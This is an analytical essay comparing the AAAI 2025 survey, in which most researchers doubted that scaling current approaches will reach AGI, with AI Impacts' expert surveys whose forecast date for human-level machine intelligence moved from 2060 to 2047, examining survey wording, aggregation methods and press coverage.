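# Why AI researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI while their forecast dates move earlier

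## The two survey findings and why they seem to conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is used here to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental work, though people who run surveys define the term differently or leave it undefined. They have polled AI experts about AGI since at least 2009, and two recent results seem to conflict. For a 2025 report on the future of the field, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The research group AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In 2022,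 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, the 2023 forecast moved that date to 2047.

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models while keeping the methods largely the same. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Early in 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). The phrase "current approaches" in the AAAI survey covers more than language models.

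The AAAI survey asked whether a given method will lead to AGI (a pathway question), while ESPAI asked when a given level of AI will arrive by any method (a date question). Someone who answers "unlikely" to the AAAI question could still expect AGI in 2035 or in 2100, and someone who answers "2047" to the ESPAI question could expect either a bigger language model or something nobody has yet thought of.

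### What "a 50% chance by 2047" means

No respondent need have named the year 2047. ESPAI respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would go on without major disruption. Each of them supplied three pairs of a year and a probability: say, a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 80. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points (a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times), and this gave them the person's probability for every other year as well. Then they averaged the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI will have arrived by year t, and there are n respondents,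 the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

The survey's 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 is an average of respondents' probabilities, so it does not show that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by then. Three people who put the chance at 90%, 50% and 10% would average 50%, and so would two people if one were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and the other were certain that it would not. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call 2047 the survey's median. It is the median of the averaged curve, but the middle respondent may well have given a different year.

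AI Impacts first published the older date as 2059 rather than 2060, a difference too small to affect the comparison. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in a preprint of the same paper, attribute the change to minor code changes and better data cleaning.

### The argument

Written out, the apparent contradiction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most AI researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI.
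2. AI researchers' expected dates for AGI have moved earlier.
3. Someone who doubts current methods should expect AGI to be far off.
4. The surveys behind premises 1 and 2 asked the same kind of people about the same thing at about the same time.
5. Therefore, AI researchers hold conflicting views about AGI.

If most researchers doubt current methods, and doubters should expect a late date for AGI, then most researchers should expect a late date. By Premise 4, this conclusion applies to the people who gave ESPAI their forecasts as well as to those who answered the AAAI survey. But the ESPAI forecasts have been moving earlier, which conflicts with that conclusion.

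The minority who believe in scaling may have pulled the ESPAI average forward by giving very early dates while the doubters' forecasts stayed the same, but arithmetic limits how much of the conflict this can explain. Under premise 4, 76% of the ESPAI respondents were also doubters and meant the same thing by HLMI as the AAAI respondents meant by AGI. Even if the other 24% were all certain of HLMI by 2047, they would contribute only 24 percentage points to the 50% average. The remaining 26 points would have to come from the doubters, whose own average would then be about 34% (0.26 divided by 0.76). If the non-doubters were only 75% confident, the doubters' average would have to be about 42%.

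So if the argument's premises are true, the doubters gave HLMI at least a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2047. Either people can reasonably doubt current methods and still give it those odds, or the two surveys are less alike than premise 4 implies, or a one-in-three chance by 2047 counts as expecting AGI to be far off.

### One finding without the other

Writers who need only one of the two results seldom have to reconcile it with the other. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reviews expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The review reports the 2047 date and the 13-year shift, and concludes that as of 2023 a significant fraction of researchers thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility. It never mentions the AAAI survey, although it includes forecasts from February 2026, eleven months after the AAAI report came out. The omission is defensible because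 the review is about dates and the AAAI result is not a date. 80,000 Hours also warns that the ESPAI respondents have no special skill at forecasting and gave inconsistent answers. Even so, a reader could finish the review without learning that most respondents to a later survey doubted the methods on which forecasts of early AGI largely depend.

Sceptical journalists have tended to start from the 76%. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* opens with that figure and gives no forecast date beside it. The opening also narrows the question from current approaches in general to large language models. "Dead end" is a fair if colourful description of an answer about whether current approaches will lead to AGI, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about when AGI will arrive.

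The Fortune story more clearly treats doubts about a method as doubts about a date. It first gives the forecasts of company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026". It then counters them with LeCun's remark about scaling LLMs and the AAAI result. Amodei's claim was about a date and the reply is about a method, so it answers him only for a reader who already accepts something like premise 3.

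The New York Times came closer to stating that premise in an article headlined *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, as reproduced on Slashdot. The newspaper reported that many scientists think AGI will take a new idea. It said this idea "could arrive tomorrow", but that the industry would then need years to develop it. This is a reason to link doubt to delay, but a weak one, because "years" of development would fit a date in the early 2030s as well as one in 2047.

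Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that AGI is far away because general intelligence requires fast and efficient learning, current systems learn slowly and inefficiently, and scaling will not fix that. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. To show that this view is less of an outlier than it looks, Bouchard points out that AI experts and skilled forecasters have median dates "past 2045", but does not mention that the date in the largest survey of AI researchers had moved 13 years closer between one round and the next. Bouchard thus uses a forecast in the late 2040s as a reason to think AGI is distant, while 80,000 Hours uses such a forecast as part of its evidence that timelines are shrinking.

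### Earlier than before, but not soon

AI Impacts' October 2023 survey put the even-odds date at 2047, 24 years away. The 2022 survey had put it 37 years away. It is therefore accurate to say both that the forecast moved much earlier in little more than a year and that the date was still distant.

Answers to a second ESPAI question, about the full automation of labor (FAOL), show the same pattern more starkly. FAOL is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but was still 93 years away. The 48-year shift alone could give the impression that AI researchers had come to see FAOL as imminent.

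If "soon" means within a few years, the early end of the forecast is the relevant part, and it moved much less than the middle. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, a shift of two years, while the year for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A 10% chance within four years is not negligible, and someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI might care about it more than about the 2047 date. But respondents had already given nearly as early a year for that 10% chance in 2022.

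All this matters to the argument because premise 2 speaks only of dates moving earlier. Taken literally, that does not collide with anything. A researcher could think AGI far off in 2022, think it somewhat less far off in 2023, and doubt current methods throughout. To produce an outright contradiction, premise 2 would have to be replaced by something stronger:

2\*. AI researchers now expect AGI soon.

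The ESPAI result supports 2\* only if 24 years counts as soon. It may count as soon for a government planning its schools or pensions, but not for the company leaders in the 80,000 Hours review, who were talking about two to five years. Premise 3 has to use the same standard. If 24 years is soon, the argument needs a reason why people who doubt current methods should expect to wait longer than that.

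The change in the date is still puzzling. The HLMI date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues describe the time before the 2023 survey as an eventful year, with the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 among other systems. 80,000 Hours reads the new dates as a sign that researchers were as surprised as everyone else by the success of language models. The timing fits that reading but isn't enough to establish it. If that reading is right, progress with current methods brought the date forward, even though most people in the field apparently think that scaling up those methods will not lead to AGI.

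Bouchard makes a version of this point. Someone may think that the missing knowledge could turn up at any time, and that AGI might therefore come soon. But Bouchard argues that such a person arguably should not have moved their forecast earlier because of the last ten years of AI progress. If AGI requires an idea nobody has had, it is unclear why a better chatbot should make that idea seem closer. This objection is better than the one in the newspapers, which depends on 2047 being soon. It assumes only that the people who moved their dates earlier are the same people who doubt current methods, and that progress with those methods tells us little about when others will arrive.

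The next two sections cover premise 1, on researchers' doubts, and premise 2, on their forecast dates. The two after that test premise 3, the inference from doubt to delay, first by examining the argument and then by checking it against a panel whose members answered questions about both obstacles and dates. Three more sections examine premise 4 by looking at what each survey meant by AGI, who answered, and when.

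## Surveys that asked whether current methods will be enough

Premise 1 is that most AI researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI. The main evidence is one question in the AAAI survey. A 2022 survey of researchers who work on language gives some support, and another survey from the winter of 2024–25 bears on the premise less directly. Most respondents in all three were sceptical. But in the AAAI and 2022 surveys, the majority rejected the strong claim that scaling is enough by itself, and someone can reject that claim while thinking that current methods may help to reach AGI.

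### The AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of AI research, with a chapter on each of 17 topics. They worked on it from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Rossi also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the society's staff prepared and sent out a survey on the same topics. About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students, according to AAAI. The report's introduction doesn't give the survey's sampling method, response rate or dates. The survey must have closed before 7 March 2025, when *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) announced the finished report.

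The scaling question was how likely "scaling up" current AI approaches was to lead to AGI, Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*. The 76% combines the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely", so it doesn't show how many people had mild doubts and how many were nearly certain that scaling would fail. Someone who put the chance at 30% could reasonably have answered "unlikely". The other 24% didn't necessarily believe scaling would work, since some of them would be undecided if the scale had a middle option.

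It is also doubtful that all 475 respondents answered this question. Respondents chose which topics to take, and most topics with an available figure drew only about a third of them. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% answered the reasoning questions and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on hype, Brooks gives 36%. For two more topics, the number of respondents can be worked out because the chapters print percentages to two decimal places. The percentages on AI agents (68.86%, 54.49% and 41.32%) match 115, 91 and 69 people out of 167. Those on ethics and safety (58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88%) match 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160.

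| Topic | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | just over 55% | 262 |
| Perception and reality | 36% | 171 |
| Agents | 35% | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 |

If the share of respondents who answered the AGI questions falls within this range, the 76% represents between 112 and 199 people. If all 475 had answered, it would represent 361. AGI attracts more interest than most of these topics, so a number near the top of the range or above it would not be surprising.

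A majority of 76% is too large to be due to chance, even in a group of 150, where the margin of sampling error is usually about seven percentage points. Self-selection is a more serious worry, because people who skipped the AGI questions may have had different views from those who answered. For doubters to be a minority of all 475, the people who skipped would have to be at most about half as likely to doubt scaling as the people who answered, which is possible but would need some explanation. If 147 people answered and 112 of them were doubters, fewer than 126 of the 328 who skipped, or about 38%, could share the doubt. If 262 people answered, the limit falls to about 18%.

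According to a forum post, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This counts against the possibility that the AGI questions attracted people devoted to building AGI, in which case the 76% who called scaling unlikely to work would understate the doubt in the wider group. The 23% who preferred pursuing AGI directly nearly match the share who did not call scaling unlikely to work, though nothing shows that they were the same people.

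### What the doubters think is missing

Of the AAAI respondents who answered a question about reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least 50% of the techniques in an AI system would have to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logical relationships, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) explains. In Cyc, a long-running project, people write down facts such as "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children". Given the rule that seeing someone you love makes you smile, the program can deduce that seeing your daughter would make you smile. A neural network has no such list of rules and instead learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between its parts. It might reach the same conclusion because it had been trained on many sentences about parents and children.

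A quarter of respondents (24.8%) set the minimum symbolic share at 75% or more, 38.2% set it at 25% or less, and the remaining 37% chose something in between. It is unclear what these percentages measure, since a system that is "50% symbolic" could owe half its code, half its computing or half the credit for its results to symbolic methods. The answers are therefore probably better evidence of how much respondents value symbolic methods than of how anyone should build a machine.

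For many of these respondents, then, the missing piece is an old idea. AAAI dates the field's work on machine reasoning back to Logic Theorist, a program from 1956. Rossi shares the view that neural networks need help of this kind. *Beyond big models*, Brodsky's interview for IBM, where Rossi works, quotes an example in which a language model could generate an answer and a symbolic component could check whether it makes logical sense. A researcher who wants a system like that doubts that scaling is enough, but would keep the language model and would not be waiting for a new idea.

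Combining the two kinds of AI is harder than the example suggests. Scientific American describes a test in which the language model GPT-3 had to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language. The output looked right at first, but its errors included making the date the thing that touched the object.

The 61.8% and the 76% come from different sets of questions, which respondents could answer or skip separately, and the question about symbolic AI concerned human-level reasoning, which is narrower than AGI. The 61.8% therefore can't simply be taken as the reason for the 76%. Scientific American combines the two results, reporting that AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, that the vast majority said no, and that most said a heavy dose of symbolic AI would be needed instead.

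Researchers who agree that scaling is not enough disagree about the remedy. LeCun, whom news reports often quote alongside the AAAI result, has called neurosymbolic approaches (combinations of neural networks and symbolic AI) "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Stuart Russell, a member of the AAAI panel, told Live Science that the trouble with current approaches is that they all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes in one direction from input to output. In his view, such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly. When AAAI asked what would make AI more factual, the most popular of six options was research on new neural network architectures, which need not be symbolic. Of the respondents, 73% marked this research as important or very important.

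### The 2022 survey of language researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of computers and human language. The survey, called the NLP Community Metasurvey, ran in May and June 2022. The results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of the about 6,300 people who met that condition.

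Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. There was no middle option, and respondents were instructed to pick a side if they leaned even slightly. The statement about scaling was that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP", given whatever computing power and data "could come to exist this century". Only 17% agreed or weakly agreed.

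Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding statement. They present it as a strong version of the "bitter lesson", a thesis from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods that draw on ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Someone could agree with Sutton about the past and still reject the survey's statement, because a single important application that scaling can't solve is enough to make it false. The statement is also not about AGI. Someone might think that scaling will solve every problem in NLP but still leave machines unable to do many things that people can do. Finally, the statement covers only what existing techniques can do by the end of the century, so someone who disagreed with it could still expect a new technique to solve the same problems next year.

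Respondents to the 2022 survey also guessed how others would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree with the scaling statement, nearly three times the share who did. This was the largest such error in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected what NLP researchers thought. Company announcements can also lead readers to overestimate how many researchers believe in scaling.

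By contrast, 57% of respondents agreed that recent developments in large-scale modelling, such as language models, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI". Michael and colleagues left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred.

If 83% rejected the scaling statement and 57% accepted the one about steps toward AGI, then at least 40% did both, since the two percentages add up to 140. The figure is approximate because the percentages leave out people who gave no opinion on a statement. Still, a large group, perhaps as much as half the sample, thought that large-scale modelling had brought AGI significantly closer and that scaling would not solve everything even in NLP. These views are consistent, because a method can be a significant step toward a goal without being enough to reach it.

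On other questions, 72% agreed that the field focused too much on scaling up models. Someone could agree with that and still think scaling is useful, because the statement is about how researchers divide their effort. About half (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power.

The NLP researchers agreed less about what else was needed. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong inductive biases designed by experts, which are assumptions built into a system so that it does not have to learn everything from data. Since 83% rejected the scaling statement, at least about a third of the sample must have rejected it without endorsing linguistic structure as the remedy. The AAAI panel and its critics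 also agreed much more that current methods were not enough than on what else was needed.

In a poll from the early 2010s on the website of PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, 170 respondents picked one or more research approaches that they thought would contribute to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science got 47.9%, artificial neural networks 39.6%, faster computing hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Nearly a third (32.5%) picked methods that were still completely unknown. The poll asked only what would contribute, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought that faster hardware or any other approach would be sufficient, or even necessary.

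The 17% in the 2022 survey and the 24% of AAAI respondents who did not call scaling unlikely to work are not comparable enough to show that belief in scaling is slowly growing. The statements were about different goals, one of the groups may include undecided people, and the surveys drew on different communities.

### What "scaling up current approaches" could mean

Three claims about current methods are easy to confuse:

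- **Scaling alone is enough.** AGI will come from bigger versions of today's systems.
- **Scaling with modest changes is enough.** AGI will come from systems recognisably like today's, after improvements of the kind that engineers make every year.
- **Language models are a dead end.** AGI will come from something else, and work on language models does little to bring it closer.

Most AAAI respondents thought it at best unlikely that scaling alone is enough. This doesn't show that they rejected the claim that modest changes to current methods would be enough, still less that they think language models are a dead end. The NLP survey comes closest to testing the dead-end claim, and a majority of its respondents saw large-scale modelling as a significant step toward AGI.

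The claim about modest changes is hard to classify, because it depends on how much a method can change before it stops being a current approach. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that current architectures, scaled up with enough data, are learning something general about intelligence. They include "scaffolding" in this view, such as giving a model tools, letting it look up documents and having it work through a problem in steps. A respondent could count scaffolding as part of current approaches or as an addition to them. Reasoning models are hard to classify for the same reason. They use more computation, which resembles scaling, but they use it in a new way, by spending more time and computing power on each query.

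The line between neural and symbolic AI is less clear than the survey answers suggest. Scientific American counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic, and describes systems in which a language model turns a problem into Python code, runs the code and translates the result back into ordinary language. By that definition, a chatbot that writes and runs a program to check its arithmetic is already partly symbolic. Some respondents who wanted more symbolic methods may therefore have wanted more of what developers were already building.

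Some indirect evidence suggests that AAAI respondents differed over what "current approaches" covered. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% of them thought this but did not call scaling up current approaches unlikely to succeed. Some may have been undecided about scaling. Others may have counted symbolic methods among the current approaches, which would be reasonable for an AAAI member who had long worked on logic.

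The question also doesn't show why a respondent doubts scaling. Sarma and colleagues separate two issues: whether scaling will keep producing better systems, and whether the abilities it produces will ever amount to general intelligence. Someone who expects the industry to run out of training data or money could answer "unlikely" because of the first issue alone, and might still believe that scaling would work if it could continue. LeCun and Russell raise the second issue, because they think the methods themselves are unsuitable.

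Sarma and colleagues also describe a particularly strong doubt, that current architectures may be unable even to invent the architectures that would reach AGI. Someone with a weaker doubt could think that scaled-up systems will fall short of AGI but will help researchers find what is missing. That person could answer the AAAI question either way, depending on whether they count AGI reached with that help as a success for scaling.

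A third survey bears more directly on the middle claim. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers in AI, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems built on language models are intelligent. Respondents were less sceptical about "future systems based on a similar technology", a phrase that allows for changes beyond scaling up. So some researchers who deny that today's models are intelligent think that their successors could be. However, being intelligent is not the same as being AGI, and some people might call a system intelligent even if it falls well short of matching humans in every area.

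Although 71% of these respondents declined to call current systems intelligent, smaller majorities said that the systems lacked abilities that respondents most often considered important for intelligence: 59% said they lacked reasoning, 55% adaptability and 54% generalization (handling new kinds of data and situations). Højer and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that researchers hesitate to state definitively what current systems cannot do.

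On this evidence, premise 1 needs a qualification:

1\*. Most AI researchers doubt that scaling up current methods, with nothing important added, will reach AGI.

The surveys support 1\* fairly well, at least for the kinds of people who answered them. They do not support the original premise if "current methods" includes whatever engineers develop from those methods over the next ten or twenty years. This makes the rest of the argument harder to defend, because someone who accepts only 1\* may think the important addition already exists in a laboratory or even a textbook.

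### How the press reported the 76%

Most news reports repeated the survey's figure but changed what the question had asked about. Live Science replaced "current approaches" with large language models. The Decoder's headline also referred to language models, although its article discusses existing AI systems in general. Fortune quoted the original phrase correctly, but a photo caption on another copy of the same news agency story, Barfield's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI*, said that respondents had doubted "'scaling up' LLMs". TechSpot stayed closer to the original, paraphrasing it as adding computing power and data to current AI models.

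The change from "current approaches" to "language models" is a smaller error than it looks. Language models are among the current approaches, so anyone who thinks that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI should think the same of scaling up language models. If anything, Live Science understated the doubt. Respondents who doubted only language models could still have high hopes for another existing method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The survey's question covered those methods too.

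"Dead end" is the more serious distortion. Live Science and Landymore both used the phrase in a headline, and Live Science also wrote that most of the researchers polled believe tech companies have arrived at one. RTInsights used milder words, reporting that a significant majority doubted that the current technology of large language models would culminate in AGI. These reports turn doubt that scaling is enough into doubt about the technology itself, which the scaling question did not cover. The word "culminate" hides the difference, since a technology can be part of what eventually works without being all of it.

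Live Science also overstated how many people were behind its figures. It reported that 79% of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI did not match reality. According to Brooks, only 36% of respondents answered those questions, so the 79% represented about 135 people. Brooks warned readers, on the same page as the number, to keep this self-selection in mind.

The 76% figure is still cited and has few alternatives. Scientific American used AAAI's survey as its survey evidence when it covered the debate over symbolic AI in November 2025. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues treated whether scaling is enough as an open question on which AGI forecasts depend. A month later, AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, said in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that the report was unfinished and that the society planned to add chapters in the coming months,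 but did not mention surveying the community again.

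## Surveys that asked when human-level AI will arrive

Premise 2 is that AI researchers' expected dates for AGI have moved earlier. Showing this requires surveys that asked the same question more than once, and the main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues later compared it with the surveys of 2022 and 2023.

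| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of HLMI by | Wait until the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years |

(The 37 years belongs with 2059, the date AI Impacts first published for the 2022 survey.)

Almost all the movement in the 50% date came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a first write-up of the 2022 results, correctly reports that the wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016. But six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the date itself moved only about two years earlier. A date that barely changed is still informative, because if researchers had kept saying that HLMI was 45 years away, the 2022 date would have been 2067.

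The 10% date, which matters most to people worried about a very early arrival, moved four years later and then two years earlier, so in 2023 it was still later than in 2016.

The 13-year shift is unlikely to be due to chance in who answered. Grace and colleagues tested this with Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after discarding the highest and lowest answers in each. They found p = .0001, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear in about one comparison in 10,000 if researchers' views had not changed. They ran the test only on respondents who had named years for given probabilities, roughly half of those who answered the HLMI question. AI Impacts had also invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

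Forecasts for narrower achievements moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, researchers came to expect 15 later than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected machines to master every task sooner.

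The two results are compatible because the date for HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, so the dates for easier tasks can move later without affecting it. Part of that shift may be an artefact of the survey. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, including any they thought AI could already do. Respondents can only give a future date for those tasks, and the earliest possible future date is later in each new survey.

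### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of the HLMI question. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version). Each person's answers give three points on a graph of probability against time. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question.

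AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to each person's points, averages the curves and reads off the 50% date. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one that stretches it in time, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. If someone gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the program picks the curve G that makes

(p₁ − G(t₁))² + (p₂ − G(t₂))² + (p₃ − G(t₃))²

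as small as possible.

Suppose only two people answer in 2023. Ana gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 90% chance by 2040. Ben gives it a 10% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2083. The average for 2040 is (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%, so the aggregate forecast is "a 50% chance by 2040", although Ana's 50% year is seven years earlier and Ben's is 43 years later. The aggregate year also differs from the midpoint of their two 50% years, which is 2058.

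Now suppose Ben becomes far more sceptical and adds a century to his even-odds year, making it 2183. With a gamma curve of the same shape, his probability for 2040 falls from 10% to about 2%, and the aggregate date moves only to about 2044. The date moves so little because Ben already gave the early years a low probability. If many of the people who doubt current methods are like Ben, the aggregate date barely reflects how late they expect HLMI. It can also move earlier when only people like Ana have changed their minds.

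Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers that pull up the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that in the fixed-probabilities version, the median answer for the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was 1,310.

### The effect of wording

The 2023 survey's date of 2047 combines answers to two versions of the question. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2040 among respondents given the fixed-probabilities version and in 2057 among those given the fixed-years version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-probabilities version produced earlier dates in all three surveys.

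The individual answers show the same factor of two. The median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20, compared with 10 and 40 years for the median respondent to the fixed-years version. People who are shown a date and can't picture HLMI by then may enter a small round number, while people who have to name a date may feel obliged to choose one they might live to see.

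A wording effect this large is a good reason not to take 2047 too literally, but a weaker reason to doubt that the date moved. AI Impacts has kept both versions of the question from survey to survey, so the wording affects each result in much the same way and should largely cancel out when the surveys are compared. The date still moves earlier even in a comparison biased against that trend. The half of the 2023 sample that got the fixed-years version, which draws later dates, gave 34 years, while the whole 2022 sample, including people who got the other version, gave 37. In calendar years that is 2057 against 2060, a much smaller change than the 13 years between the full samples. Comparing fixed-years answers from both surveys would be fairer and would presumably show a larger drop, because the 2022 respondents to that version must have given later dates than the 2022 sample as a whole.

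The question's wording also affects how large the apparent contradiction is. On the combined forecast, the doubters must have given HLMI an average chance of about 34% by 2047 even if the other 24% of respondents were all certain of it. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 34.7% by 2043. If the other 24% were certain, the doubters' average would be only 14% (0.107 divided by 0.76). If they were 75% confident, the doubters' average would be 22%. Someone who gives HLMI a 14% chance within 20 years is plausibly expecting a long wait, so on these figures the averages alone show little conflict.

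### How far apart the answers were

Adamczewski reports the answers to the 2023 question as they were before any curve fitting. In the table below, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low value, and 15% answered at or above the high value.

| Question | Low answer | Middle answer | High answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
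| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

About one in seven people who answered the second question put the point at which HLMI has even odds of having arrived at 2030 or earlier, and about as many put it at 2073 or later. The answers for 40 years ahead cover nearly the whole scale. A spread this wide could include a group of researchers who think that current methods have stalled and that HLMI is very distant.

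At least half of the respondents to the fixed-probabilities version gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. If 76% of all respondents to that version doubted scaling, at least 26% must belong to both groups, because 50% and 76% add up to 126%. Premise 4 therefore implies that at least a quarter of these researchers doubted scaling and still gave HLMI even odds by 2043. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of respondents to the fixed-years version doubted scaling and gave it even odds or better by 2063. This result is firmer than the arithmetic with averages because it counts people and does not depend on how confident the non-doubters were.

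The published graphs can make researchers look more united than they were. Grace and colleagues draw a band around the aggregate curve to show how precisely the survey measured the average. The band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because more people took part. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrowing does not mean respondents' predictions had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

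The aggregate curve also rises much more slowly after 50%. It reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% 16 years later, in 2047, but takes another 63 years to reach 80%, in 2110. The remaining fifth of the averaged probability is for HLMI arriving after 2110 or never.

### What the reanalysis changed

In a report that AI Impacts published in December 2024, Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data. The changes include using a more flexible kind of curve, combining the curves differently, and pooling answers about HLMI with answers about the full automation of labor (FAOL). The result is a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

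The new curves pass through all three of each respondent's points, which some of the old curves missed badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the curves hardly changed the aggregate because most of the original fits were acceptable.

To combine respondents' forecasts, Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the average. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, because a few people with extreme views pull the average up in the early years and down in the late ones. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and reports very low confidence that it is an improvement.

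The 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. When Adamczewski keeps them separate, the new method gives 50% dates very similar to the original ones. The case for pooling is that the two questions describe nearly the same event, and that people given two results tend to repeat only one. Of seven articles that cited the survey and quoted the HLMI or FAOL date, six quoted only the HLMI date. The case against pooling is that 2073 combines two sets of answers that are decades apart, so it matches hardly anyone's forecast.

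Instead of publishing a single year, Adamczewski suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. Even this summary leaves out how much the experts disagreed. In a quarter of the pooled forecasts, the chance of full automation by 2048 was below 1%, and in another quarter it was above 60%.

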